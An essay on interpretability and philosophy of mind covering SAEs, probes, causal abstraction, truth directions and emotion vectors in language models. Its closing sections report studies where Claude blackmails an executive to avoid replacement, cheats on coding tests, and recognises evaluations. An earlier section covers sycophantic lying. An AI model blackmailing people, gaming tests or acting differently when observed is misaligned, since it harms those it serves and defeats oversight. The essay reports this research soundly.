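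They mention two ways to respond. People could ask only that explanations help them predict and control a network, in which case it doesn't matter if there are many explanations. Or people could demand stricter tests, such as accounting for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out. The staircase light shows why stricter tests can help, since the neurons each person had left out showed that their explanations were wrong.

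### Two scales or two interpreters?

Rival dictionaries could be like Davidson's Fahrenheit and Celsius, or like Dennett's two interpreters, who bet differently because they disagree about what is noise.

If the sets of features from rival SAEs are like temperature scales, we should be able to convert one into the other and make the same predictions with both. We can do this for two pairs of axes on a flat sheet by calculating a point's coordinates on one pair from its coordinates on the other. But features from rival SAEs may be active on different texts, and the SAEs may leave out different parts of an activation, so there may be no exact conversion.

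Checking that two dictionaries fit the same activations isn't enough. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that two accounts can agree about everything researchers have observed and still differ about what would happen if researchers changed an activation in a way that never occurs naturally. We need to remove a feature from the running network, restore the network, remove its supposed counterpart in the other dictionary, and compare the results.

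Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this with two networks that process images, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings, took 128 features from each SAE and paired every one with its closest match in each of the other four, for 2,560 pairs per setting. The error for a pair is

error = (size of the difference between the two effects)² ÷ (size of the first effect)²

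and a pair passes if this is at most 0.25. For example, suppose that removing the first feature changes two numbers in the output by 4 and 2. If removing its match changes them by 3 and 1, the error is (1² + 1²) ÷ (4² + 2²) = 0.1, and the pair passes. If the changes are 1 and 3, the error is (3² + 1²) ÷ 20 = 0.5, and it fails.

Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs or used an SAE whose directions stayed random. So in some cases two SAEs had found nearly the same thing, and a researcher could use either feature. In the other cases, a prediction based on one SAE's feature would have been wrong about its supposed counterpart.

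The test has not settled the question for language models. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous benchmark, under review when they wrote, that also compares SAEs with different seeds by the effects of removing features. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) provides related evidence from a model that analyses astronomical images. When the researchers steered the model with 15 dictionaries, the results varied between seeds by more than the size of the effect they were looking for.

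Two dictionaries can fail the test without being like Dennett's two interpreters, who were right equally often. To show that a pair is like the interpreters, researchers would have to find two dictionaries that give conflicting predictions about the same interventions but are equally accurate overall. Ghosh and colleagues come closest, since some of their SAEs shared few features but had similar average scores on tests that involve removing features. However, they did not compare the SAEs' predictions for each intervention.

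A tie between dictionaries would also be easier to break than a tie between interpretations of a person, because researchers can rerun a network on the same input as often as they like and change any activation. Some disagreements may be only about names. Li notes that two features can have the same direction but be active on different parts of an image. If one responds to a dog's head and the other to its whole body, removing them will have different effects. Both effects are facts about the network, and researchers only have to choose which feature to call the "dog feature".

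## Whether a finding comes from the model or from the tool

Even if every SAE found the same features in a network, the features could still be products of the method, just as astronomers who share a scratched lens will all see the same line across the moon. Researchers need evidence that a finding depends on what the network has learned and does, not only on the method they used. Probes are the clearest example of this problem.

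### Readable but unused

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. Its value is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's output stays exactly the same. A probe can read the subject's gender perfectly from this neuron, even though the model never uses its value.

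Nobody adds such neurons to real models, but training can leave similar information behind. Hu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abhilasha Ravichander and others, who found that models encode properties of language that their training task does not require. Also in 2021, Yanai Elazar and others found that a probe's accuracy did not reliably show how much a model's behaviour depended on the property being probed. Similarly, scientists can tell what kind of object someone is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify the object.

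Another problem is that a powerful probe may work out the property by itself. Suppose that an activation records the positions of two switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down, and we want to know whether exactly one is up. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. It cannot do this task, because if either switch alone takes the total above the threshold, both together will take it higher still, when the answer should be "no". A probe with an extra layer of neurons can do it, but its success shows only that the two positions are in the activation. With a large enough probe we could "find" almost anything that someone can compute from a text, such as whether it has an even number of letters.

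Researchers often allow only linear probes for this reason. But a linear probe with thousands of weights can still memorise a lot, so in 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The network cannot have learned these labels, so any success must come from the probe's capacity to memorise. Suppose a probe is 97 per cent accurate at telling nouns from verbs. This is weak evidence about the network if the probe is also 95 per cent accurate on arbitrary labels, but much stronger evidence if it is only 60 per cent accurate on them.

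Others have measured how accuracy improves as probes become more complex, or counted the bits needed to describe what the probe has learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that researchers never settled which probes to allow. None of these controls would show that the model ignores the extra gender neuron, because even the simplest probe can read it. To discover that, someone has to change the neuron's value and see that the model's output stays the same.

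### Testing the tool on noise

Biologists can check a microscope for artefacts by looking at an empty slide. Two groups have done something similar with SAEs, one by randomising the network and the other by randomising the SAE.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family and on copies whose parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts in training, were random. (A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models.) The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers took 100 features from each SAE and had another language model describe each feature from the texts that activated it. To score a description, they showed the language model texts with some words marked and asked it to judge, from the description, whether the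 marked words were the ones that activated the feature.

In the largest model, the descriptions' scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained one, even though a network with random parameters has learned nothing. To check that descriptions could fail the test, Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model on noise, giving each word a new list of random numbers every time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance.

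The noise result suggests why random networks score so well. In an ordinary random network, the word "Tuesday" starts as the same list of numbers each time, and the random arithmetic that follows may leave the word easy to pick out. An SAE can then learn a direction that "the word Tuesday" describes accurately. Heap and colleagues found some support for this explanation in small artificial networks but did not settle what happens in the large ones.

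Other measurements did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider range of words, while the random models' features mostly responded to one or a few words at every depth. The description scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models. Adam Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted considerably more structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones.

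In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and others left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. They made three versions for comparison with a normal SAE:

- One had random directions, and training could change only when each direction was active.
- Another had random rules for what each entry responds to, and training could change the directions and the thresholds for activity.
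- The third let the directions move, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

On Gemma-2-2B, a normal SAE accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the activations, the third version for 79 per cent, and the first two for about 60. A language model using descriptions of features predicted which texts would activate them with 90 per cent accuracy for a normal SAE and 88 per cent for the third version. When one feature was used to detect a concept, random directions were as accurate as learned ones, at 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

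In the last test, an intervention, the researchers replaced some of the SAE's values for "Paris" with its values for "Tokyo" to see whether the model would place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. A normal SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 out of 1 at most settings, and the third version scored up to 0.78. The version with random directions scored about 0.6, which is worse than normal but surprisingly good, perhaps because the researchers used training to choose which values to swap and had tens of thousands of random directions to choose from.

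The third version is less random than it sounds, however. Suppose that a real feature lies at right angles to an entry's starting direction. The entry can move to

0.8 × starting direction + 0.6 × real feature,

which still has a similarity of 0.8 to where it started, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its similarity to the real feature is now 0.6, not far below the 0.7 that researchers usually count as a match. So an SAE of this kind can learn a good deal about a network, and its high scores do not show that there was nothing to learn. The versions with fully random parts are a better comparison, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and on the Paris test.

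Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial activations, each made from about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When all the directions were equally common, three of the designs accounted for about two-thirds of the variation but recovered almost none of the directions; one of them recovered 3. The fourth design recovered 99.9 per cent. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth design recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent.

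These experiments refute the common argument that an SAE must have found what the network learned because its features are easy to describe and rebuild the activations well. They do not show that networks have no learned features, and neither group claims this. Some other kinds of evidence do pass this sort of check. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues found that features recur across SAEs far more often in a trained GPT-2 than in one with random weights.

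### What happens when people change a feature

Hacking believed in electrons because physicists could use them to change other things. Interpretability researchers can also intervene on what they think they have found. If ablating a feature stops a model from doing something, the model seems to need that feature. If steering with a feature produces a behaviour, the feature is enough to produce it in that setting. Patching tests whether a feature carries the difference between two inputs.

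Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried steering Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs. Their best example was a feature in layer 18 that responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Given the words "My favorite drink is", the model normally continued with a margarita, but it wrote about coffee when they strengthened the feature. Given a sentence about something harvested in Brazil that Swedes have at breakfast, the model normally named coffee. When they weakened the feature, it instead described a health product that was "100% natural".

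Many of their other attempts went wrong:

| Feature's label | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | Strengthened it slightly and asked for a favourite sport | The answer changed from baseball to soccer; tennis came only with a stronger push |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | Strengthened it and asked for an example of a bird | The answer changed from a hummingbird to an American robin, at all three strengths |
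| Effects of coffee on health | Strengthened it and asked for a favourite drink | A push of 5 gave coffee, 6 gave tea, and 8 began to damage the grammar |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Weakened it in a text about photography | The model avoided the word "exposure" |
| References to coffee | Weakened it in a text about a funeral | The model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" |

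In the coffin example, the feature responded to the letters "coff", and changing it affected words that contain them. The feature therefore passed Hacking's test and only its label was wrong, which is the problem Putnam raised for Hacking. Here the steering experiment exposed the mistake.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so their results do not show how often steering fails. But they found three features in different layers with the same label, "references to coffee", that behaved differently both when reading and when steering. Another feature, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96 per cent of the pieces of text. They conclude that researchers should care less about what a feature represents and more about whether they can predict the effect of changing it, much as regulators approve a drug without knowing everything it does in the body. That is sensible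 advice about safety, but someone who wants to know how the model works still has to explain why the change had its effect.

### Why an effect does not reveal a part's role

Intervening on one part of a system also changes how other parts behave, which can make the result misleading. Hu and colleagues note that suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region soon recover. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions that were receiving signals from the silenced one, so that region looks more important for singing than it is. The opposite mistake is also possible in language models. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that when they removed parts of a model, later parts partly compensated, by amounts that varied between texts. So the model may have been using a part even if removing it has little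 effect.

An intervention can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case that Aleksandar Makelov and others found in 2024, which we can simplify to two neurons. Suppose a model makes verbs agree with their subjects using other parts of the network. The first neuron is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, but it has no effect on the rest of the network. The second neuron is always 0 on ordinary text, but it would make the next verb plural if it rose above 0.5.

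The two neurons have the values (−1, 0) for "The key" and (1, 0) for "the keys". Suppose we patch along the diagonal direction between them, (0.71, 0.71). The projections are −0.71 and 0.71, so replacing the first sentence's projection with the second's adds about 1 to each neuron. This changes the first sentence's values to (0, 1), and the model writes a plural verb. The patch moved information from a neuron that the rest of the model doesn't use to one that is normally inactive, so the diagonal only appears to be the direction the model uses to keep track of plurals.

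Zhengxuan Wu and others replied to Makelov that an intervention can involve an unused direction and still be faithful, because a network's real representation may partly overlap with such a direction. Their point is fair, but it means we cannot tell from a successful patch whether the intervention is faithful.

When researchers replace an activation with an SAE's edited version of it, they also discard whatever the SAE failed to capture, and this loss alone may change the model's behaviour. They can avoid this by keeping the original activation and adding only the difference that the edit makes. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend comparing the result with an equally large change in another direction and using replacement values that occur naturally.

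### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stricter test because researchers must predict the effect of every intervention. They propose a simple causal model, such as a short algorithm, and check whether changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network (*Bucketing the Good Apples*, 2026).

Consider a network that reads two pairs of letters and answers "yes" if the letters match in both pairs or in neither. AABB and ABCD get "yes", while AABC gets "no". A natural algorithm computes two intermediate values, P and Q. P is 1 if the first two letters match and 0 if they do not, Q is the same for the last two, and the answer is "yes" when P and Q are equal.

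Suppose the network has two neurons in its middle layer, u and v, and outputs "yes" when 1.4v − 0.2u is between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Input | P | Q | u | v | 1.4v − 0.2u | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| AABC | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | No |
| ABCC | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −1 | No |
| AABB | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0 | Yes |

The network always gives the right answer, but that does not show that it computes P. We can test whether it does as follows.

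1. Run the algorithm on AABB, but take the value of P from ABCC. P becomes 0 and Q stays at 1, so the answer should change to "no".
2. Guess that neuron u stands for P, and make the matching change in the network. We run it on AABB but set u to 0.8, its value for ABCC. The total is 1.4 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, so the network still answers "yes". The guess has failed.
3. Repeat this for all 16 combinations of two inputs. Changing u gives the answer the algorithm predicts in 8 of the 16 cases, and so does changing v. Neither is better than tossing a coin.
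4. Try a direction instead of a neuron. The projection on the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 1 for AABB and 0 for ABCC, so we remove one unit of that direction from (1.4, 0.2). This leaves (0.8, −0.6), and the network answers "no", as it should. This works in all 16 cases.

So the network does have a counterpart to P, but it is spread over two neurons. In real networks, researchers look for such directions with distributed alignment search. They leave the network unchanged and train a rotation of its activations until swapping parts of the rotated activations has the effects the algorithm predicts.

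A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated, nearly any network that performs a task matches any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that the network never gives two different inputs the same activation, that each layer can lead to every possible answer, and that the network has enough neurons.

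The assumption that different inputs produce different activations explains most of the result. A complicated enough map can use each activation as a serial number to identify the input, then compute what the algorithm would do next and select an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map therefore carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only outputs the result.

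Experiments have produced such maps. On a task like the one with letters, flexible maps matched an untrained network to the algorithm more than 80 per cent of the time. Another task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm for this task checks the order in which the names appear and picks the right one. The match was 100 per cent in language models with random parameters, which cannot do the task.

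This resembles Newman's objection to Ramsey sentences, which is that some relation will always fit if we can choose any relation. We then learn almost nothing about how a network works from the claim that it carries out a particular algorithm, because hardly any intervention result could count against that claim.

### Which maps to allow

Allowing only linear maps gives the claim some content again. Sutter and colleagues followed a 410-million-parameter Pythia model as it learned the task with names, which it began to manage after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible map gave a nearly perfect match from the start, while a linear map's match improved roughly as the model did and came close to perfect only at the end. When they trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. So another useful restriction is to require a map to work on cases that weren't used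 to build it.

But even linear maps can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues used maps that were only slightly more flexible than rotations. In a Pythia model, one of these maps made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, and nobody thinks the model follows one. The map had joined a direction that differs between masculine and feminine subjects to an unrelated direction that affects verbs. This is like the trick with the two neurons, except that the second direction may also be active in normal use.

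Their other example, which researchers had taken seriously, is carrying in addition. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the right-hand column to the left, and a linear map seemed to find this step in Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing the "carry" value with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, changed the model's answer from 91 to 81. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. The researchers acknowledge that the model might have compensated for the loss. But they also found that the direction separating sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. In the same check on subject-verb agreement, the two directions lined up.

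The choice of maps is partly a convention, so whether a network "really" carries the one depends in part on which maps researchers decide to allow. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and admit that they have no formal argument for their own preference for linear maps here.

Still, the way networks work also gives us reasons to choose linear maps. Layers typically begin by multiplying the numbers they receive by weights and adding the results, so a later layer can easily use whatever a linear map picks out. That makes a linear match better evidence than one that needs a map with several layers of its own. But linear maps may not be enough, because there is strong evidence that networks store some information in other ways.

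Researchers choose which maps to allow, but whether any rotation passes the test on new names depends on the network. Similarly, Dennett's observers choose how much noise to tolerate, but they can't choose whether a pattern fits the data within that limit.

### From readable to mechanism

Hu and colleagues propose that researchers separate these kinds of evidence by asking four questions in order: whether information can be read from a network, whether the network uses it, what the part that carries it does, and how such parts work together as a mechanism. A study need not address all four, but it should not present an answer to one as an answer to another.

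A probe could show that information about the carried one is readable. To show that the model uses it, researchers would have to remove or change it and find that later steps of the addition change too. To show what it does, they would have to predict the effects in detail: swapping the value should change the tens digit by exactly one and leave the last digit alone. A mechanism would also include the parts that add the last digits and the parts that pass the result to the next column.

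The feature in Llama shows why the order of the tests matters. Swapping its value changed the tens digit as a real carry would, so it seemed to pass the test for carrying. But the model could apparently add just as well without it. Researchers who went straight to the more impressive swapping test would have described in detail the role of something the model probably does not use.

Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis. Someone who looks only for single features will tend to find them, even if the network uses a larger pattern of activity. They recommend checking at neighbouring levels, for example by testing whether a group of neurons still carries the information after the most selective ones are left out. Depending on the result, researchers may need to start again with a different candidate.

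They illustrate the last step, from jobs to a mechanism, with a 2016 experiment on mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, the activity of neurons on both sides of its brain predicts what it will do. When scientists briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. The scientists concluded that either side can hold the plan and restore it to the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown whether it recovered by itself or with help from the other.

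## Whether a language model really has beliefs and emotions

When a language model answers that Paris is in France, people naturally say it believes this. Philosophers disagree about what would make them right. Representationalists such as Fodor require an inner state that stands for Paris being in France and helps cause what the model does. Interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett hold that a system has beliefs if beliefs best explain its behaviour. Pragmatists ask what we gain by talking this way. The same disagreement arises when someone calls a model desperate or calm.

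### Looking for beliefs inside the model

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They consider five conditions that philosophers have proposed for an inner state to count as a representation: carrying information about the world, helping to cause behaviour, supporting sensible reasoning, sharing the structure of what it represents, and resulting from a process of selection such as evolution. They argue that language models meet all five, with training as the process of selection.

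Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the rules or the board. Using probes, they could read from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Because the probes might have computed the board state themselves, the researchers also edited the activations to fit a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. Memorisation doesn't explain the model's success either. Every game starts with one of four moves, and when the researchers removed all games starting with one of them from the training data, the model did just as well on those games.

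This is good evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board, but a thing can represent something without having beliefs about it, as a map represents a coastline. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for counting an inner state as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the state mostly marks true statements as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
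- Coherence: the marks fit together. If "Paris is in France" counts as true, "Paris is not in France" should count as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
- Uniformity: the model marks truth in the same way for cities, numbers and everything else.
- Use: the model relies on the marks when it decides what to write. If researchers push "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should give worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

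Accuracy and coherence alone don't show that a model has beliefs. In any collection of simple facts, "most Westerners believe this" applies to nearly the same sentences as "this is true", and it is nearly as coherent. Use is the hardest condition to test, because researchers don't know what determines a model's output. A model that aimed to deceive people would also do better with true beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein want the state to be useful to interpreters as well as to the model, so they call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. If a model kept track of truth differently for every subject, researchers would have no systematic way to find its beliefs. But this would not show that the model had no beliefs, just as a diary written in an unbreakable code still has entries. Herrmann and Levinstein partly accept this, granting that such a model would have beliefs in some sense.

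In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sets researchers the ambitious goal of "thought logging". A thought logger would take a description of an AI system's algorithm, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, and list what the system believes, wants and so on over time. He notes that we can do this for humans only piecemeal, based largely on behaviour. To build a thought logger, researchers would have to decide what makes an entry correct.

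Even philosophers who define beliefs by their causal role disagree about whether a language model has them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares how two such accounts apply to language agents, which are programs built around a language model that store their plans and information as text. Fodor requires inner states that largely fit our everyday generalisations about belief and desire. Someone who also requires the inner workings to resemble a human's may deny that language agents qualify. David Lewis put everyday psychology into Ramsey sentences and counted as beliefs whatever states make those sentences true. Language agents seem to pass this test almost automatically, because their designers made the stored text work as everyday psychology describes. To avoid Newman's objection, though, we also have to check that the stored text guides what the agent does.

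### The search for a truth direction

If a model marked every statement as true or false along a single direction in its activations, that direction would be an obvious candidate for belief. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but none of their statements contained a "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, so the probes had apparently found something other than truth.

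In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) looked for truth directions at every layer of four small models. They scored each probe by how often it would rate a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe always rates the false statement higher.

In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" scored nearly 1 on new sentences of the same kind but about 0 on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". We would expect this from a probe that detects whether the city and country match but ignores the "not". In the middle layers, probes trained on the same simple sentences worked on both kinds.

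Other failures persisted. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a certain country scored only 0.57 on claims about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82 on them, so the information was present but along a different direction. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. With that question added, a probe trained on sums with three operations scored only 0.59 even on new sums of the same kind. But Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could do these sums, and a model that cannot work out the answer may have no belief for a probe to find.

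In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes for one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on what the researchers called sycophantic lying. To collect examples of this, they asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with an invented biography of the user, such as someone with a doctorate in mathematics who believes the answer is A. They counted it as a lie if the model changed its answer to agree with the user.

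Some of these answers may not be lies. A student who gives up an answer when a mathematician disagrees may have changed her mind, and a model might similarly treat the user's claim as evidence. If so, a probe that doesn't mark the new answer as false would be correct. Researchers could check this by testing whether the model uses its old answer or its new one in a later calculation.

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of truth and lying, and it worked well on all of them. They conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist. They then steered Llama 3.1 8B along these directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions. On average, the specialised directions raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5 per cent, while the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent.

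The general direction does well on accuracy and uniformity but seems to fail on use, while the specialised directions show some signs of use but are not uniform. The effects were small, and the general direction may have done badly because it mixed facts with sycophancy. Still, nobody has yet found a truth direction that clearly meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

### Judging by behaviour

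For an interpretationist, the lack of a single truth direction matters only if it affects what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem for this view is instability. A model can behave very differently when a question is reworded slightly, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing any goal.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another, the next day, wants to write a good poem. Or the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. The second reply needs independent support, because otherwise we could explain away any inconsistency as a lie. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs and desires remains an open question.

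In 2024 they and Herrmann recommended looking inside models partly because there was little behaviour to study. A model only produced text, and nobody could test its confidence by offering it a bet, because it had no use for the winnings. This argument is weaker now that models also search the web, run code and send emails.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers should start from behaviour. They think that finding an inner state and matching it to a list of features of belief is too fragile a method. Even in Othello-GPT, the results depend heavily on whether researchers look for black and white pieces or for the current player's and the opponent's pieces.

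Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent, and rely on this in court, without believing it. Acceptance changes with the stakes, while belief is supposed to respond to evidence and stay the same across settings. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the model does. Friedman and Duede also suggest varying its training, instructions, prompt wording and tools, and how much of the conversation it can see.

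They borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with electric fields, and scientists had studied how these fish respond to signals applied to the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, the scientists realised that signals from prey reach a much smaller area of the body. They tested signals like these and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

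This is a good argument against testing a probe in only one setting, but researchers can vary the setting while they examine a model's internals, as Ying and colleagues did. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behaviour can also mislead, because a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it. They accept that work on a model's internals is worthwhile, but think it will provide the smaller part of the explanation.

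### When it is reasonable to talk this way

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) applies Dennett's idea of real patterns to the characters that models play. On this account, a character's mind exists only when a conversation displays the pattern, however fully a prompt describes the character. For a company's default assistant, the pattern depends on both the model's training and the developer's instructions. Psychological explanations also help more when the character is more detailed, since we can predict little about a character if we know only that it is a cheerful pirate.

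The view that beliefs exist only when someone displays them fits the suggestion that each conversation creates a separate agent. But the view is odd, since a sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France. One could reply that a sleeping person has one set of dispositions, while an idle model has the dispositions of many characters, and nothing has yet selected one character.

Another reason to attribute beliefs is that doing so can change behaviour. People who say to a child "you know it's wrong to hit" are partly telling the child how to behave. Philosophers call this mindshaping, and Friedman and Duede accept that it might be a good reason to attribute beliefs to models, if models respond to it in the right way. If a model became more consistent because people treated it as having beliefs, they would be helping to make those attributions true.

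On Rorty's later view, the only question to ask about a vocabulary is how well it serves a purpose. But people have different purposes. A company that sells an AI companion may find it very useful for customers to say that the companion loves them. A pragmatist can object that saying this does not help customers predict what the companion will do. But then the pragmatist faces the question Dennett put to Rorty, of why some descriptions predict better than others. Here the answer will involve either the model's inner states or a pattern in its behaviour.

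### Emotion concepts in Claude

The most detailed study of emotions in a language model is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", conveying the emotion without using the word or a direct synonym. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed directions along which activations varied a lot in emotionally neutral conversations. This gave one direction, or vector, for each emotion.

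These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user still sounded happy.

To test whether the vectors affect what the model prefers, the researchers had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to have higher ratings, and those that activated "hostile" more tended to have lower ones. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would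 be chosen about 77 per cent of the time after steering with "blissful" and about 15 per cent after steering with "hostile".

In another test, the model acts as a company's email assistant. It learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Steering at a strength of 0.05 means adding a vector one-twentieth as long as a typical activation.

| Steering | Model blackmails the executive |
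|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The researchers also gave the model coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Its rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent when they steered it strongly away from "desperate" to about 70 per cent when they steered it strongly towards "desperate".

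Opposite pushes had opposite effects, which would be hard to explain as damage to the model. Unpleasant emotions don't always make it behave worse, since pushes towards "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail. With a strong push towards "angry", the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage, as an enraged person might.

But the vectors track whichever emotion is most relevant to the next few words, and do not seem to record a lasting mood. They work in much the same way for the user, the assistant and characters in stories. The researchers also trained a probe to find emotions that a speaker was feeling but not showing, and in such cases it chose the right one of 15 emotions 76 per cent of the time. In ordinary documents, however, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. Sofroniew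 and colleagues point out that a model can use earlier text at any point, so it may not need a lasting state to behave consistently.

They call what they found "functional emotions", meaning humanlike patterns of behaviour that depend on inner representations of emotion concepts. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, objects that emotions in animals do more than this. Fear changes what an animal attends to, how fast it decides and what it is motivated to do, while Claude's representations change its output without reorganising Claude in these ways. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly interprets the evidence as being about emotion concepts, not complete emotions. This dispute is partly about which functions something must have to count as an emotion, and both sides can accept that the "desperate" vector made blackmail more likely.

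### When the inside and the behaviour disagree

In one coding task, the model had to add up lists of numbers impossibly fast. It cheated 30 per cent of the time without steering, and 100 per cent of the time when the researchers steered it towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05. Yet the text it wrote seemed calm, with no clear sign of desperation.

| Case | Representationalist | Interpretationist | Pragmatist |
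|---|---|---|---|
| The "desperate" vector is high but the text is calm | The model is desperate in the functional sense, if the vector plays the right role | It is desperate only if its wider behaviour fits | The word is worth using if it warns people about cheating |
| The model agrees with a user, but a well-tested inner state marks the answer as false | It does not believe what it says | It depends which answer the model relies on elsewhere | People should not rely on its agreement |
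| The model always acts as if something is true, but no inner state stands for it | It has no such belief | It has the belief | Talk of a belief is fine while it helps |

The views also disagree about what counts as a mistake. For a representationalist, it is a mistake to attribute a belief to a model that lacks the relevant inner state, even if every prediction based on that belief comes true. For an interpretationist, it is a mistake to attribute one set of beliefs if a different set explains the model's behaviour better across new situations. For a pragmatist, the only possible mistake is to choose a way of talking that serves its purpose badly.

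In the desperation case, representationalists and interpretationists disagree less than the table suggests. The transcript looks calm, but the rates of cheating and blackmail across many runs form a pattern that an interpretationist can recognise, and the vector helps explain it. Looking inside the model was also useful because behaviour alone can hide a problem. The final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests so often that Sofroniew and colleagues had to run the blackmail test on an earlier version.

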